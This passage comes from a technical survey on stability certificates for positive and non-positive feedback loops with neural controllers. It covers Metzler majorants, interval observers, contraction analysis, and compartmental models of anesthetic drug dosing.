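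The last three designs guarantee stability both during and after learning, as long as the true plant lies in the interval, but they do not guarantee that training reaches a good controller. The choice of sector also involves a tradeoff between the range of gains available to the network and the certified decay rate. With the sector $[-4, -2.4]$ the certified rate is only 0.2, whereas $[-4, -3]$ gives 2 but leaves a range of gains less than two thirds as wide.

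Reinforcement learning, in which the controller improves by trial and error, usually explores by adding random variations to the control signal. A variation of fixed size breaks the sector bound near $y = 0$, where the bound forces $u$ toward zero. If the program adds the variation before the projection, or to the gain instead of the signal, the resulting variation in $u$ shrinks with $y$ and the certificate stays valid.

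### Computing a gain from measured data

Miller and colleagues compute a gain directly from measurements of the state, the input and the state's rate of change, without the model that has supplied the interval so far. If the noise in each measured rate is at most $\epsilon$, each measurement gives two linear inequalities per state on the entries of $A$ and $B$, and the plants that satisfy all of them form a consistent set. For example, suppose $x' = ax + u$, and an engineer measures $x' = 4.1$ at $x = 2$ and $u = 0$ with noise of at most 0.1. Then $a$ lies between 2 and 2.1, so any gain below $-2.1$ stabilizes the plant.

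With many states, the same $K$ and $w$ must satisfy the stability and sign constraints for every plant in the consistent set. Miller and colleagues use an extension of Farkas' lemma, by which one set of linear inequalities implies another exactly when each inequality in the second set follows from a nonnegative combination of those in the first. The multipliers in these combinations become extra unknowns. They multiply only measured numbers, so the problem stays a linear program, and its solution is a certificate that anyone can check by adding up inequalities.

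The alternative is to check every vertex of the consistent set. In one example from Miller and colleagues, with three states, two inputs and 50 measurements, the set has 308,672 vertices, but only 62 inequalities are needed to describe it. The program still grows much faster than the test for a known plant. Miller and colleagues estimate that its solution time grows roughly as $n^{12.5}$ with a solver that does not exploit the many zeros in the constraints.

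Their first test plant has three states and an unstable eigenvalue of 0.49. From five measurements with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the program found a gain that stabilizes every plant consistent with the data. For the true plant, the printed $K$ and $w$ pass both tests and guarantee a decay rate of about 0.12. In the example with 50 measurements, the controller was designed to reduce the peak-to-peak gain from disturbances to outputs. This gain is 32.2 without control, 3.74 with the best linear controller for the known plant, and at most 4.50 with the controller designed from data. Not knowing the plant therefore raised the guaranteed gain by about 20%.

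Too few measurements can leave the program without a solution. For a plant that switches between two modes, Miller and colleagues found one controller for both modes from 55 measurements. With 20, they could find only a separate controller for each mode.

The guarantee starts only when the program has a solution and the new controller takes over, so it does not cover the experiment that produced the data, which may be risky with an unstable plant. To reduce this risk, the engineer can collect the data under a controller from one of the sector designs above, certified for a wide initial interval. The data then narrow the interval, and in the running example each reduction of $\delta$ widens the admissible range of gains by the same amount. If $\delta$ falls from 1 to 0.5, the range grows from $[-4, -2.33)$ to $[-4.25, -2.08)$. But a stable loop makes learning harder, because noise hides the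 state's motion as the state decays. The engineer must therefore keep disturbing the loop or restart it to obtain useful data.

### Adapting while the plant runs

An adaptive controller updates its model of the plant during operation. *Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems* (Rantzer, 2020) assumes that the plant is one of finitely many known candidates and designs the controller for the worst candidate and the worst disturbance. This bounds the $L_2$ gain, which compares the energy of the disturbance with that of the response, even during the learning phase. In a test where the controller was not given the sign of the actuator's effect, it acted more strongly at first, which revealed the sign. A second adaptation took longer because the older data still supported the previous model.

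This theory covers general linear plants, and a bound on energy does not keep states nonnegative. A controller that tests the wrong sign may well drive a concentration below zero in the model, where the bounds for positive systems no longer apply.

*Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2024), by Richard Pates and Anders Rantzer, enforces positivity through a constraint on the input. The controller minimizes a cost that is linear in the states and inputs, subject to $|u| \le Ex$, where $E$ is a nonnegative matrix chosen so that every allowed input keeps the next state nonnegative. The problem then reduces to a linear program. The minimum cost from state $x$ is a weighted sum $p^\top x$, so the best input always lies at one end of its allowed range and the optimal controller is linear.

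An example is the discrete-time plant $x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)$ with $|u| \le 0.9x$ and a cost equal to the sum of the present and all future states. The best input is $u = -0.9x$, which multiplies the state by 0.3 at each step and gives a total cost of $x/0.7$. A learning algorithm for this problem has to estimate only the entries of $p$, one for each state variable.

The symmetric sector constraint $|u| \le Ex$ keeps the state nonnegative during learning, whichever allowed inputs the algorithm tries, but it does not guarantee stability. It allows $u = 0$, with which the state in the example grows by 20% per step. A one-sided sector such as $-0.9x \le u \le -0.3x$ would also keep every trial stable, since each step would multiply the state by a factor between 0.3 and 0.9.

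Two newer papers extend this work to unknown or random plants. *Minimax Optimal Adaptive Control for Systems on Cones* (2025) studies worst-case adaptation for systems whose states must stay in a cone, such as the set of nonnegative vectors. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) studies random systems of this kind, with a cost that depends on both risk and the average outcome.

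## Certificates for loops that are not positive

The proofs so far require the closed-loop matrix to have no negative off-diagonal entries. Many loops have negative ones because the controller overcorrects, an integrator feeds back with a minus sign, or the states are positions and velocities. Much of the theory still applies to these loops if we bound the absolute values of the states instead of the states themselves.

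### The Metzler majorant

The Metzler majorant of a matrix keeps the diagonal and replaces every off-diagonal entry by its absolute value. For an interval matrix, each entry takes its worst value, which gives the matrix $G$ with

$$g_{ii} = (A_{\text{high}})_{ii}, \qquad g_{ij} = \max\bigl(|(A_{\text{low}})_{ij}|,\ |(A_{\text{high}})_{ij}|\bigr) \ \text{ for } i \ne j.$$

$G$ is always Metzler. If every matrix in the interval is Metzler, $G$ is simply the upper endpoint.

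Let $x' = A(t)x$, where $A(t)$ may vary in any way within the interval. While $x_i$ is not zero, $|x_i|$ changes at the rate $x_i'$ times the sign of $x_i$. The diagonal term contributes $a_{ii}|x_i|$ and each other term at most $|a_{ij}||x_j|$. At a moment when $x_i = 0$, the diagonal term vanishes and $|x_i|$ rises at the rate $|x_i'|$, so the same bound holds. Hence

$$\frac{d}{dt}|x| \;\le\; G|x|.$$

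Now let $z' = Gz$ start at $z(0) = |x(0)|$. The gap $z - |x|$ starts at zero and grows at least as fast as $G$ times itself. Since $G$ is Metzler, the gap never becomes negative, and so

$$|x(t)| \;\le\; e^{Gt}\,|x(0)|.$$

So if $G$ is Hurwitz, every loop in the interval decays to zero from starting states of any sign. The row test still checks whether $G$ is Hurwitz using linear inequalities, and the earlier boxes and disturbance limits apply to $|x|$ with $G$ as the matrix.

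In the running example, positivity required $\sigma \ge -4$ in $u = \sigma y$. At $\sigma = -5$, some off-diagonal entries can be as low as $-1$, but the rows of $G$ sum to $-7$, $-8$ and $-7$. The certified decay rate is therefore at least 7, compared with 5 for the best gain that keeps the loop positive.

This certificate also covers a wider range of neural controllers. Suppose a network's ratio $\Phi(y)/y$ stays between $\sigma_1$ and $-2.44$ for positive and negative outputs $y$. For any $\sigma_1$ down to $-6.56$, $G$ equals the earlier upper matrix $M$, so the certified rate is still 0.32.

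### What the majorant gives away

A Hurwitz majorant is sufficient for stability but not necessary, as *Robustness of Exponential Stability of a Class of Switched Linear Systems* notes. The matrix

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -2 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues $-1 \pm 2i$, so its trajectories spiral into zero. Its majorant has 2 in both off-diagonal positions and eigenvalues $1$ and $-3$. In the original system the two states oppose each other, whereas in the majorant they reinforce each other.

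The test is exact for a larger set of matrices, those with diagonal entries at most $g_{ii}$ and off-diagonal entries between $-g_{ij}$ and $g_{ij}$. $G$ belongs to this set, so the whole set is stable exactly when $G$ is. The test is therefore conservative when the signs of the entries are known and help stability.

Strong negative feedback is such a case. Harapanahalli and colleagues consider $-tvv^\top$, where $v$ is a vector of ones and $t > 0$. This matrix has no positive eigenvalue, but its majorant has the eigenvalue $t(n-2)$, which grows with both the gain and the number of states. The feedback term in the running example has this form. $G$ stops being Hurwitz when the gain is lowered to about $-14.25$, although every plant in the interval is stable at any gain of $-5$ or below. This stability follows from the sum of squared states, which decreases at a gain of $-5$. Lowering the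 gain further to $-k$ adds $-2(k-5)y^2$ to the sum's derivative, and this term is never positive.

A mass on a spring with a damper fails the test at every setting. With mass $m$, stiffness $k$ and damping $c$, position and velocity follow

$$\begin{bmatrix} p' \\ v' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -k/m & -c/m \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} p \\ v \end{bmatrix}.$$

The majorant has a zero on its diagonal, so it cannot be Hurwitz, because a Hurwitz Metzler matrix has only negative diagonal entries. Changing the units of position or velocity does not change the diagonal, so no choice of $w$ helps. The loop with integral action fails the test for the same reason.

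### Changing coordinates

A mixture of position and velocity can pass where the two separate variables fail. Let $z = Rx$ with $R$ invertible, so that the matrix becomes $RAR^{-1}$. Take $m = 1$, $k = 2$ and $c = 3$, which gives an overdamped system with eigenvalues $-1$ and $-2$. The modal coordinates, each of which follows a single eigenvalue, are

$$z_1 = 2p + v, \qquad z_2 = p + v.$$

They satisfy $z_1' = -z_1$ and $z_2' = -2z_2$. The matrix is now diagonal, so it equals its own majorant and passes.

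Uncertainty in the original entries spreads under this change. Let the stiffness be $2 + \delta_k$ and the damping $3 + \delta_c$. In modal coordinates the matrix is

$$\begin{bmatrix} -1 - \delta_k + \delta_c & \delta_k - 2\delta_c \\ -\delta_k + \delta_c & -2 + \delta_k - 2\delta_c \end{bmatrix}.$$

Two uncertain entries have become four. If both errors are at most $d$ in size, the worst-case majorant is

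$$G = \begin{bmatrix} -1 + 2d & 3d \\ 2d & -2 + 3d \end{bmatrix},$$

which is Hurwitz exactly when $d < 2/7 \approx 0.29$. Any fixed system with positive stiffness and damping is stable, so the true limit is $d = 2$, seven times as large. Keeping $\delta_k$ and $\delta_c$ as the unknowns, which removed the false alarm for the two tanks, does not help here, because both entries in a row reach their worst values at the same combination of errors.

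In general, errors of size $\Delta$ in the entries of $A$ become errors of size $|R|\,\Delta\,|R^{-1}|$. For the mass-spring-damper, this product is inversely proportional to the gap between the two eigenvalues, so even a small uncertainty makes the modal test fail close to critical damping, where the eigenvalues meet.

With less damping the eigenvalues are a complex pair $\sigma \pm i\omega$, with $\omega > 0$, and no real coordinates make the matrix diagonal. One can still bring it to the form

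$$\begin{bmatrix} \sigma & \omega \\ -\omega & \sigma \end{bmatrix},$$

whose majorant has the dominant eigenvalue $\sigma + \omega$. The test therefore passes if $\sigma < -\omega$. For the mass-spring-damper this means $c^2 > 2mk$, or a damping ratio above about 0.71.

No other pair of real coordinates does better. In any such pair, the diagonal entries $a$ and $d$ sum to $2\sigma$, so $ad \le \sigma^2$. The off-diagonal entries have opposite signs, so replacing them with their absolute values changes the determinant to $2ad - (\sigma^2 + \omega^2)$, which is at most $\sigma^2 - \omega^2$. The majorant can be Hurwitz only if its determinant is positive, which requires $\sigma^2 > \omega^2$. The example with eigenvalues $-1 \pm 2i$ therefore fails in every pair of real coordinates.

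### Adding coordinates

The remedy is to use more coordinates than states. *Time-Invariant Polytopic and Interval Observers for Uncertain Linear Systems via Non-Square Transformation* (Zhu, Pati and Yong, 2025) builds on the older theorem that a linear system $x' = Ax$ is stable exactly when $RA = QR$ for some matrix $R$ and square matrix $Q$, where $R$ has full column rank and at least as many rows as columns, and every row of $Q$'s majorant has a negative sum. The coordinates $z = Rx$ then follow $z' = Qz$, and the largest $|z_i|$ is a Lyapunov function.

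For a complex pair, the rows of $R$ are $m$ directions spaced evenly over half a turn. The construction works when $\tan(\pi/2m) < |\sigma|/\omega$, and the certified decay rate is $|\sigma| - \omega\tan(\pi/2m)$. With eigenvalues $-1 \pm 2i$, the smallest possible $m$ is 4. The four coordinates are

$$x_1, \qquad \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad x_2, \qquad \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The first coordinate follows $z_1' = -3z_1 + 2.83z_2$, and the others have the same two coefficients up to sign. Every row of the majorant has a negative sum, about $-0.17$, so the test passes. In the original plane, the region where every $|z_i|$ is at most 1 is an octagon, and trajectories enter smaller and smaller copies of it. With ten coordinates, the region is a 20-sided polygon and the certified decay rate is 0.68, compared with a true rate of 1.

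*Practical Stabilization of Switched Affine Systems under Dwell Time* proves a version of this equivalence by stacking $R$ on top of $-R$, which turns $Q$ into a Metzler matrix of twice the size.

Uncertainty spreads here too, because an error $E$ in $A$ adds $RER^\dagger$ to $Q$, where $R^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $R$. With equal weights, the certificate for the example holds for errors of up to about 0.05 in every entry of $A$ when it uses four coordinates, and up to about 0.19 when it uses ten. Every fixed matrix in the interval remains stable for errors of up to 1.

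### Interval observers

An interval observer computes a lower and an upper bound on each state while the system runs, using the measured output and known bounds on the disturbances. Jean-Luc Gouzé and colleagues proposed such observers around 2000 for uncertain biological systems. The system need not be positive, because only the errors of the two bounds must stay nonnegative.

Let $x' = Ax + d$ and $y = Cx$, with $d$ between $d_{\text{low}}$ and $d_{\text{high}}$. The lower bound follows

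$$x_{\text{low}}' = (A - LC)x_{\text{low}} + Ly + d_{\text{low}},$$

where the engineer chooses the gain matrix $L$. The error $e = x - x_{\text{low}}$ satisfies $e' = (A - LC)e + d - d_{\text{low}}$. If $A - LC$ is Metzler and $e$ starts nonnegative, it stays so. The upper bound works in the same way. If $A - LC$ is also Hurwitz, the distance between the bounds settles to a level set by the disturbance.

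The mass-spring-damper, which always fails the majorant test in its own coordinates, is an easy case for this method. Suppose the sensor measures position and $m = 1$. Choosing $L = (1, -k)^\top$ gives

$$A - LC = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 0 & -c \end{bmatrix},$$

which is Metzler and Hurwitz for any positive damping. If the stiffness is known only to within an interval of width $\Delta_k$, the spring force becomes a disturbance with known bounds, because the position is measured. With the mass held at position $p$, the velocity bounds settle $\Delta_k|p|/c$ apart.

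Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks*, add a neural network to the loop. They run two auxiliary networks that bound the true network's output below and above, using the same layer-by-layer interval arithmetic as the sector recursion. They warn that the bounds may grow arbitrarily far apart, because these conditions guarantee only that the bounds enclose the state. They therefore limit the errors by adding constraints on the activation functions and choosing $L$ through a series of optimization problems. They test the design on a simulated controller for a vehicle's sideways motion.

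A simpler test for the width uses the product of absolute weights $\Gamma$ from the global sector bound. With tanh or ReLU activations, the two auxiliary outputs differ by at most $\Gamma$ times the distance between the state bounds. If both bounds use the same $L$ and the network acts through $B \ge 0$, this distance stays bounded when $A - LC + B\Gamma$ is Hurwitz. The test adds $B\Gamma$ even if the network stabilizes the loop, so $L$ alone must provide the decay.

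Sometimes no $L$ makes $A - LC$ Metzler. For this case, *Interval Observer of Minimal Error Dynamics* (2019) designs the observer in coordinates $z = Rx$. If $R = R^+ - R^-$ with both parts nonnegative, the upper disturbance bound becomes $R^+d_{\text{high}} - R^-d_{\text{low}}$, which takes the worst-case bound for each entry of $R$. Converting the resulting bounds back to the original states loosens them further. *Systematic interval observer design for linear systems* (Dinh and Tran, 2024) instead uses a dynamic transformation into a higher-dimensional system, for which an interval observer always exists. If the measurements determine the state and the added dynamics are fast enough, the method also gives bounds on the original states after a finite time.

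In discrete time, some very stable systems are not positive. The error equation $x(k+1) = -0.1x(k)$, an example in *Optimal Interval Observers for Bounded Jacobian Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2024), shrinks the error tenfold at every step, but it is not positive because its coefficient is negative.

Zhu and colleagues drop the Metzler requirement. They choose $L$ so that $A - LC$ is Hurwitz, then build $R$ and $Q$ for that matrix. The majorant of $Q$ governs the distance between the bounds on $z$ and is Hurwitz by construction. The method therefore works for every linear system that has a stable observer.

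In a three-state test, their observer gave smaller sets than two observers with time-varying matrices. For a lightly damped two-state system, it needed at least ten coordinates, and even with 30 its bounds converged slightly more slowly than those of the time-varying observers. Simulating their observer took 1.3 seconds with ten coordinates and 3.0 seconds with 30.

### Mixed-monotone embedding

An engineer can use an embedding system to predict bounds on a loop's states before the loop runs. No measurements are available then to correct the bounds, so they come from the model alone. The embedding system has twice as many states as the loop, a lower and an upper bound for each.

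For a known matrix, write $A = A_+ - A_-$, where $A_+$ contains the diagonal and the positive off-diagonal entries and $A_-$ the sizes of the negative ones. The embedding system is

$$x_{\text{low}}' = A_+x_{\text{low}} - A_-x_{\text{high}}, \qquad x_{\text{high}}' = A_+x_{\text{high}} - A_-x_{\text{low}}.$$

A negative entry makes the upper bound of one state push down the lower bound of another. The two errors, $x - x_{\text{low}}$ and $x_{\text{high}} - x$, follow a linear system with the matrix

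$$\begin{bmatrix} A_+ & A_- \\ A_- & A_+ \end{bmatrix}.$$

This matrix is Metzler, so both errors stay nonnegative and the true state stays between the bounds. The two errors sum to the width $x_{\text{high}} - x_{\text{low}}$, which evolves under the matrix $A_+ + A_-$, the majorant of $A$. For linear systems, the bounds therefore converge from every starting box exactly when the majorant is Hurwitz.

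*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) extends the method to nonlinear plants with neural controllers. The lower bound on $x_i$ changes at the lowest rate $x_i$ can have on the face of the current box where $x_i$ equals that bound. A trajectory can cross the bound only through this face, so the bound holds. At each time step, the verifier CROWN computes linear bounds on the network over the current box, and the program then advances one trajectory of the embedding system.

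Their worked example shows how much depends on combining plant and controller before bounding them. The plant and controller are

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad u = -3x_1 - 3x_2.$$

The task is to find boxes $|x_1| \le \xi_1$, $|x_2| \le \xi_2$ that trajectories never leave. An analysis that allows any control value the controller produces somewhere in the box certifies no box, although the plant is stable even without control. Bounding the controller separately on each face certifies boxes with $\xi_1/\xi_2$ between 0.5 and 1.25. Forming the closed-loop matrix $A + BK$, with $K = [-3,\ -3]$, before taking bounds raises the upper limit to 2.5, because the plant's coupling of $+1$ and the controller's gain of $-3$ then partly cancel. This method is the row test for the majorant of $A + BK$.

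Jafarpour and colleagues tested both ways of including the controller on a platoon of up to 50 vehicles (200 states). A neural network steered the lead vehicle, and the others followed. With 50 vehicles, predicting 1.5 seconds of motion took 2.4 seconds with separate bounds and 46 seconds with the tighter combined bounds. The tool POLAR needed about 4,260 seconds, and JuliaReach failed at 80 states and above, although both ran on a simpler version without disturbances or limits on acceleration.

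The method verified three problems from a set of standard benchmarks. It took 0.24 seconds on a spacecraft-docking problem, compared with 43.7 for POLAR, but 5.6 seconds on an oscillator problem that POLAR solved in 0.14. It could not verify the remaining benchmarks because the overestimates accumulated over their long time horizons.

These overestimates come mainly from the wrapping effect. A rotating set rarely lines up with the axes, so a box around it contains extra states, which the next step of the computation treats as possible. For the matrix with eigenvalues $-1 \pm 2i$, a square starting box of width 1 grows to a width of about 20 after three time units, even though the true set then fits in a box of width 0.07.

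Splitting the starting box helps because each piece produces a smaller overestimate. For a two-state example in discrete time, Jafarpour and colleagues used the method of *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023), which splits boxes as they become too wide. In 1.8 seconds it gave tighter sets than three competing methods did in 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. But splitting does not change the rate at which the widths grow. Another remedy is to track $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ alongside $x_1$ and $x_2$, as they did on the oscillator benchmark. Up to scaling, these are the four coordinates that produced the octagon.

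### Contraction in weighted norms

A loop is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially. This is useful when the equilibrium is unknown or the loop follows a moving target. The majorant proves contraction as well as stability. Suppose the matrix of partial derivatives of the closed loop stays in an interval matrix with majorant $G$ throughout a convex region. The difference $e$ between two trajectories then follows $e' = J(t)e$, where $J(t)$ is an average of that derivative matrix along the line between them and also lies in the interval. The proof for $|x|$ gives

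$$|e(t)| \;\le\; e^{Gt}\,|e(0)|$$

as long as both trajectories stay in the region. If $Gw \le -cw$ for some $w > 0$, the weighted ∞-norm $\max_i |e_i|/w_i$ shrinks at a rate of at least $c$. If $v^\top G \le -cv^\top$ for some $v > 0$, the weighted 1-norm $\sum_i v_i|e_i|$ does.

*Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the best certified rate is the same for every $p$-norm from 1 to ∞, as with the common Lyapunov functions for interval plants. Proskurnikov and colleagues point out that the 1- and ∞-norms have the practical advantage that the certificate still holds if a connection between two states disappears, because that only lowers an entry of $G$.

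In the running example, any two trajectories approach each other at a rate of at least 0.32 if the network's slope stays between $-6.56$ and $-2.44$. But the test can never certify a pendulum whose state variables are position and velocity, because the pendulum's derivative matrix has a zero on the diagonal.

Davydov avoids this by training a second network that supplies a symmetric positive definite matrix $M(x)$, which measures distances differently in different parts of the state space. Contraction then requires a symmetric matrix $S(x)$, built from $M$, its rate of change and the derivatives of the loop, to have no positive eigenvalue anywhere in the region, if the required rate is zero. The majorant reduces this to one check per box of states. If $G$ is the worst-case majorant of $S$ over the box, then for every vector $v$

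$$v^\top S(x)v \;\le\; |v|^\top G\,|v|,$$

so it is enough that the largest eigenvalue of $G$ is at most zero. If the check fails, the algorithm can split the box. During training, the loss adds up the positive eigenvalues of $G$ over all boxes.

For an inverted pendulum, Davydov started with 256 boxes covering angles within about 2 degrees of upright and enlarged the region each time the loss reached zero. After 20,000 training epochs, the certified region extended to 160 degrees on either side of upright and to speeds of 5.33 radians per second. Davydov set the required rate to zero for simplicity, so the certificate proves that distances between trajectories do not grow, but not that they shrink. The method also does not prove that trajectories stay in the region.

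Harapanahalli and colleagues replace the majorant with an exact maximum over $2^n$ corner matrices, which keeps the helpful signs. They also rearrange $S$ so that interval arithmetic gives tighter bounds. In a one-state example with interval data, the original expression ranges up to 1.5, which is inconclusive, while the rearranged one never exceeds 0. With both changes, they trained and certified a controller for a ten-state quadrotor in 644 seconds, checking 1,024 corners for each of 100 boxes, at a guaranteed contraction rate of 0.1. Some simulated trajectories left the certified region but later returned. The number of corners doubles with each added state and passes a billion at 30 states, whereas the majorant test needs one eigenvalue computation per box regardless of the number of states.

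## Drug dosing, heating and other plants with nonnegative states

In practice, states that cannot be negative are usually amounts held in stores, such as a drug in the body's tissues, heat in a building's rooms or cars on stretches of road. Engineers call each store a compartment.

### Why balance equations give Metzler matrices

Suppose compartment $j$ sends its contents to compartment $i$ at rate $f_{ij}$ per unit of content and loses them to the outside at rate $e_j$. With an external supply $u_i$, the balance for compartment $i$ is

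$$x_i' = -\Big(e_i + \sum_{j \ne i} f_{ji}\Big)x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} f_{ij}x_j + u_i.$$

The off-diagonal entries are the transfer rates between compartments, which cannot be negative, so the matrix is Metzler. Whatever leaves compartment $j$ for another compartment arrives there, so these terms cancel in the sum of column $j$ and only $-e_j$ remains. Hayakawa, Haddad and colleagues, in *Neural Network Adaptive Dynamic Output Feedback Control for Nonlinear Nonnegative Systems*, call a matrix compartmental if it is Metzler and has no positive column sum.

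Every eigenvalue of such a matrix is zero or has negative real part, as *Uniqueness of feasible equilibria for mass action law (MAL) kinetic systems* (2015) notes. A zero eigenvalue requires a trap, a group of compartments that material can never leave, so the matrix is Hurwitz if every compartment has a route to the outside. Rantzer's four buffers form a system of this kind. The running example does not, because its uncontrolled column sums are positive, which means its states create material, as a growing population does.

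### Propofol in three compartments

Propofol is a common intravenous anesthetic. The standard model has a central compartment for the blood and well-perfused organs, and two peripheral ones for muscle and fat. The pump delivers the drug into the first, and the body also eliminates it from there. Hayakawa and colleagues simulate a 70 kg patient with an elimination rate of 0.119 per minute and transfer rates that give

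$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -0.2729 & 0.055 & 0.0033 \\ 0.112 & -0.055 & 0 \\ 0.0419 & 0 & -0.0033 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The column sums are $-0.119$, 0 and 0, so the total amount of drug narrowly fails the column test, but $v = (1,\ 1.2,\ 1.2)$ passes. The slowest mode has a half-life of about 4.8 hours because fat returns the drug slowly.

Patients differ even after a model accounts for age, weight, height and sex. *General Purpose Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Models for Target-Controlled Infusion of Anaesthetic Drugs* reviews one such model, which draws on 30 studies and 1,033 people. *Development of extended pharmacokinetic models for propofol* estimates a coefficient of variation of 16.2% for the remaining spread in clearance, the volume of blood that the body clears of drug per minute. Clearance is the elimination rate times the central volume (*Learning pharmacometric covariate model structures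 with symbolic regression networks*), so at a fixed volume the elimination rate has the same relative spread. The estimate comes from a model with two compartments and an effect site, so using it here is an approximation.

Within two standard deviations, the elimination rate is between 0.080 and 0.158 per minute. Only the top-left entry of $A$ changes, ranging from $-0.312$ to $-0.234$. The matrix at the upper endpoint is Hurwitz, with a half-life of about 5.5 hours, so $A$ is Hurwitz for every patient in this interval.

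The other rates vary too. If an engineer gives every matrix entry its own interval, the upper endpoint passes only up to a spread of about 14%. Beyond that, it describes a body in which more drug arrives in muscle and fat than left the blood, which is the same false alarm as with the two tanks. Treating the five rates as the unknowns avoids this problem. The weights $v = (1,\ 1.2,\ 1.2)$ then pass the column test even if each rate is off by 50% in either direction, and also if the rates change during the operation.

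### What lowering the dose does to the signs

Anesthetists need to control the drug's effect on the brain, so the models add an effect site, whose concentration lags behind that in the blood. Let $x_4$ be this concentration multiplied by the central volume, so that $x_4' = a(x_1 - x_4)$ with $a > 0$. The other three equations stay the same because the effect site takes up a negligible amount of drug.

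A controller that lowers the dose as the concentration rises has the form $u = u^* - g(y - y^*)$, where $u^*$ is the dose that sustains the target $y^*$. If a sensor could measure the blood, with $y = x_1$, the feedback would only lower the top-left entry. The loop would then be positive and stable for every $g \ge 0$. If the measurement reflects the effect site, with $y = x_4$, the deviations from the target follow the matrix

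$$\begin{bmatrix} -0.2729 & 0.055 & 0.0033 & -g \\ 0.112 & -0.055 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.0419 & 0 & -0.0033 & 0 \\ a & 0 & 0 & -a \end{bmatrix}.$$

The effect site returns no drug to the blood, so the top-right entry of the matrix is zero without feedback, and any feedback makes it negative. In the two-compartment example from Åström and Murray, the measured compartment returns drug, so this entry starts positive and stays nonnegative if the gain is small.

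The majorant test from the previous section still applies. In the row test, $w_2$, $w_3$ and $w_4$ must be slightly above $2.04w_1$, $12.7w_1$ and $w_1$, and the first row then requires

$$g < 0.119.$$

The limit equals the elimination rate, whatever the transfer rates and $a$ are. By the earlier argument with absolute values, the same limit holds for any constant delay in the monitor. Without a delay, the test is very conservative, because the linear loop is stable for every positive $g$.

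The limit on $g$ depends on which model the engineer certifies. *Incremental Model Predictive Control for Reference Tracking of Nonlinear Anesthesia Dynamics* (Raymond, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the blood and effect site for each drug and treats the return flow from muscle and fat as a slow disturbance. With these propofol rates, the majorant of the two-state model would allow $g$ up to 0.273, more than twice the limit for the full model.

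The actual measurement is the bispectral index (BIS), a score computed from brain waves that runs from 100 in an awake patient to 0 when electrical activity ceases. Surgeons need it between 40 and 60. Hayakawa and colleagues model it as

$$\text{BIS} = 100\left(1 - \frac{c^\gamma}{c^\gamma + EC_{50}^\gamma}\right),$$

where $c$ is the effect-site concentration, $EC_{50}$ the concentration at which the index is 50, and $\gamma$ the steepness of the curve. For both patient sensitivities that they simulate, the index differs from 50 by at most about 12.6 points for each µg/ml between $c$ and $EC_{50}$. The central volume is 16 liters, so the limit on $g$ allows the controller to change the dose by about 0.15 mg per minute for each BIS point. For a patient whose elimination rate is two standard deviations below average, it allows only 0.10.

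In this linear model, holding the concentration at 5.6 µg/ml takes 10.6 mg per minute. Even for a fully awake patient, the certified controller would add only about 7.5 mg per minute. That may be enough to maintain anesthesia, but it is slow for inducing it, which should take no more than five minutes according to Raymond and colleagues.

The same gap between the test and the true limit appears with a second drug, the muscle relaxant atracurium. *Solvability of the Output Corridor Control Problem by Pulse-Modulated Feedback* (2026) uses models of 48 patients who received it. The linear part of each model has three stages in series with rates $\alpha$, $4\alpha$ and $10\alpha$, where only $\alpha$ differs between patients. If the controller feeds the last stage back to the first with a total loop gain $K$ at constant dose, the majorant test requires $K < 1$, while the linear loop is stable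 up to $K = 19.25$. Neither limit depends on $\alpha$, and both assume a continuous infusion, whereas the paper studies separate doses.

### Actuators that can only add

A pump can deliver a drug but cannot withdraw it, so the real controller is

$$u = \max\bigl(0,\ u^* - g(y - y^*)\bigr).$$

Since the plant's matrix is Metzler and the dose is never negative, the amounts of drug stay nonnegative whatever the controller does. The stability certificate still holds with the cutoff, because the cutoff can only weaken the response. The ratio of the change in dose to the change in $y$, both measured from the set point, therefore stays between $-g$ and 0. An upper limit on the pump rate has the same effect, as long as $u^*$ is below it.

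However, this sector contains zero, so the certificate can succeed only if the plant is already stable at a constant dose. Mass balance with fixed rates guarantees this stability, but the plant can lose it when the rates depend on the state.

The model of Hayakawa and colleagues contains an example. Propofol reduces cardiac output, which slows every transfer and the elimination by the common factor

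$$q(c) = \frac{1}{1 + (c/4)^3},$$

where $c$ is now the blood concentration in µg/ml. Washout to zero is still certain, because multiplying $A$ by a positive factor does not change the signs of $v^\top A$. A nonzero set point is another matter. In steady state, elimination is proportional to $c\,q(c)$, which rises to 4.0 mg per minute at 3.2 µg/ml and then falls. At the simulated target of 5.6 µg/ml it is only 2.8 mg per minute. If the concentration drifts slightly above the target under a constant dose, the body eliminates less, so the drug accumulates further.

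The linearized matrix at the target confirms this. Its off-diagonal entries are nonnegative, so the earlier tests apply, and it has an eigenvalue of about $+0.013$ per minute, which means small deviations double in about 52 minutes. Hayakawa and colleagues report that linearization shows the set point to be stable, and their stability theorem assumes that it is globally stable under a constant dose. Neither holds for their printed parameters. They say that these parameters probably exaggerate the effect on cardiac output, and a weaker effect would remove the instability.

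### Neural controllers tested on patients

The neural controller of Hayakawa and colleagues needs no model of the individual patient and keeps learning during surgery. Its network takes two earlier BIS readings and two earlier doses as inputs. An estimator converts the difference between the BIS and its target into a correction signal, which the controller uses to update the network's output weights. A projection keeps the weights bounded, and a cutoff replaces every negative dose with zero.

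The theorem guarantees that doses and drug amounts stay nonnegative and that the error eventually enters a fixed band around zero and stays there, but not that the error converges to zero. The result holds only for starting states and weights in a suitable set, and it assumes that the network can approximate the patient's unknown dynamics to a given accuracy on the region the states reach. The width of the band depends on this accuracy and on the bounds for the weights, so the proof alone does not give a width in BIS points for a particular patient.

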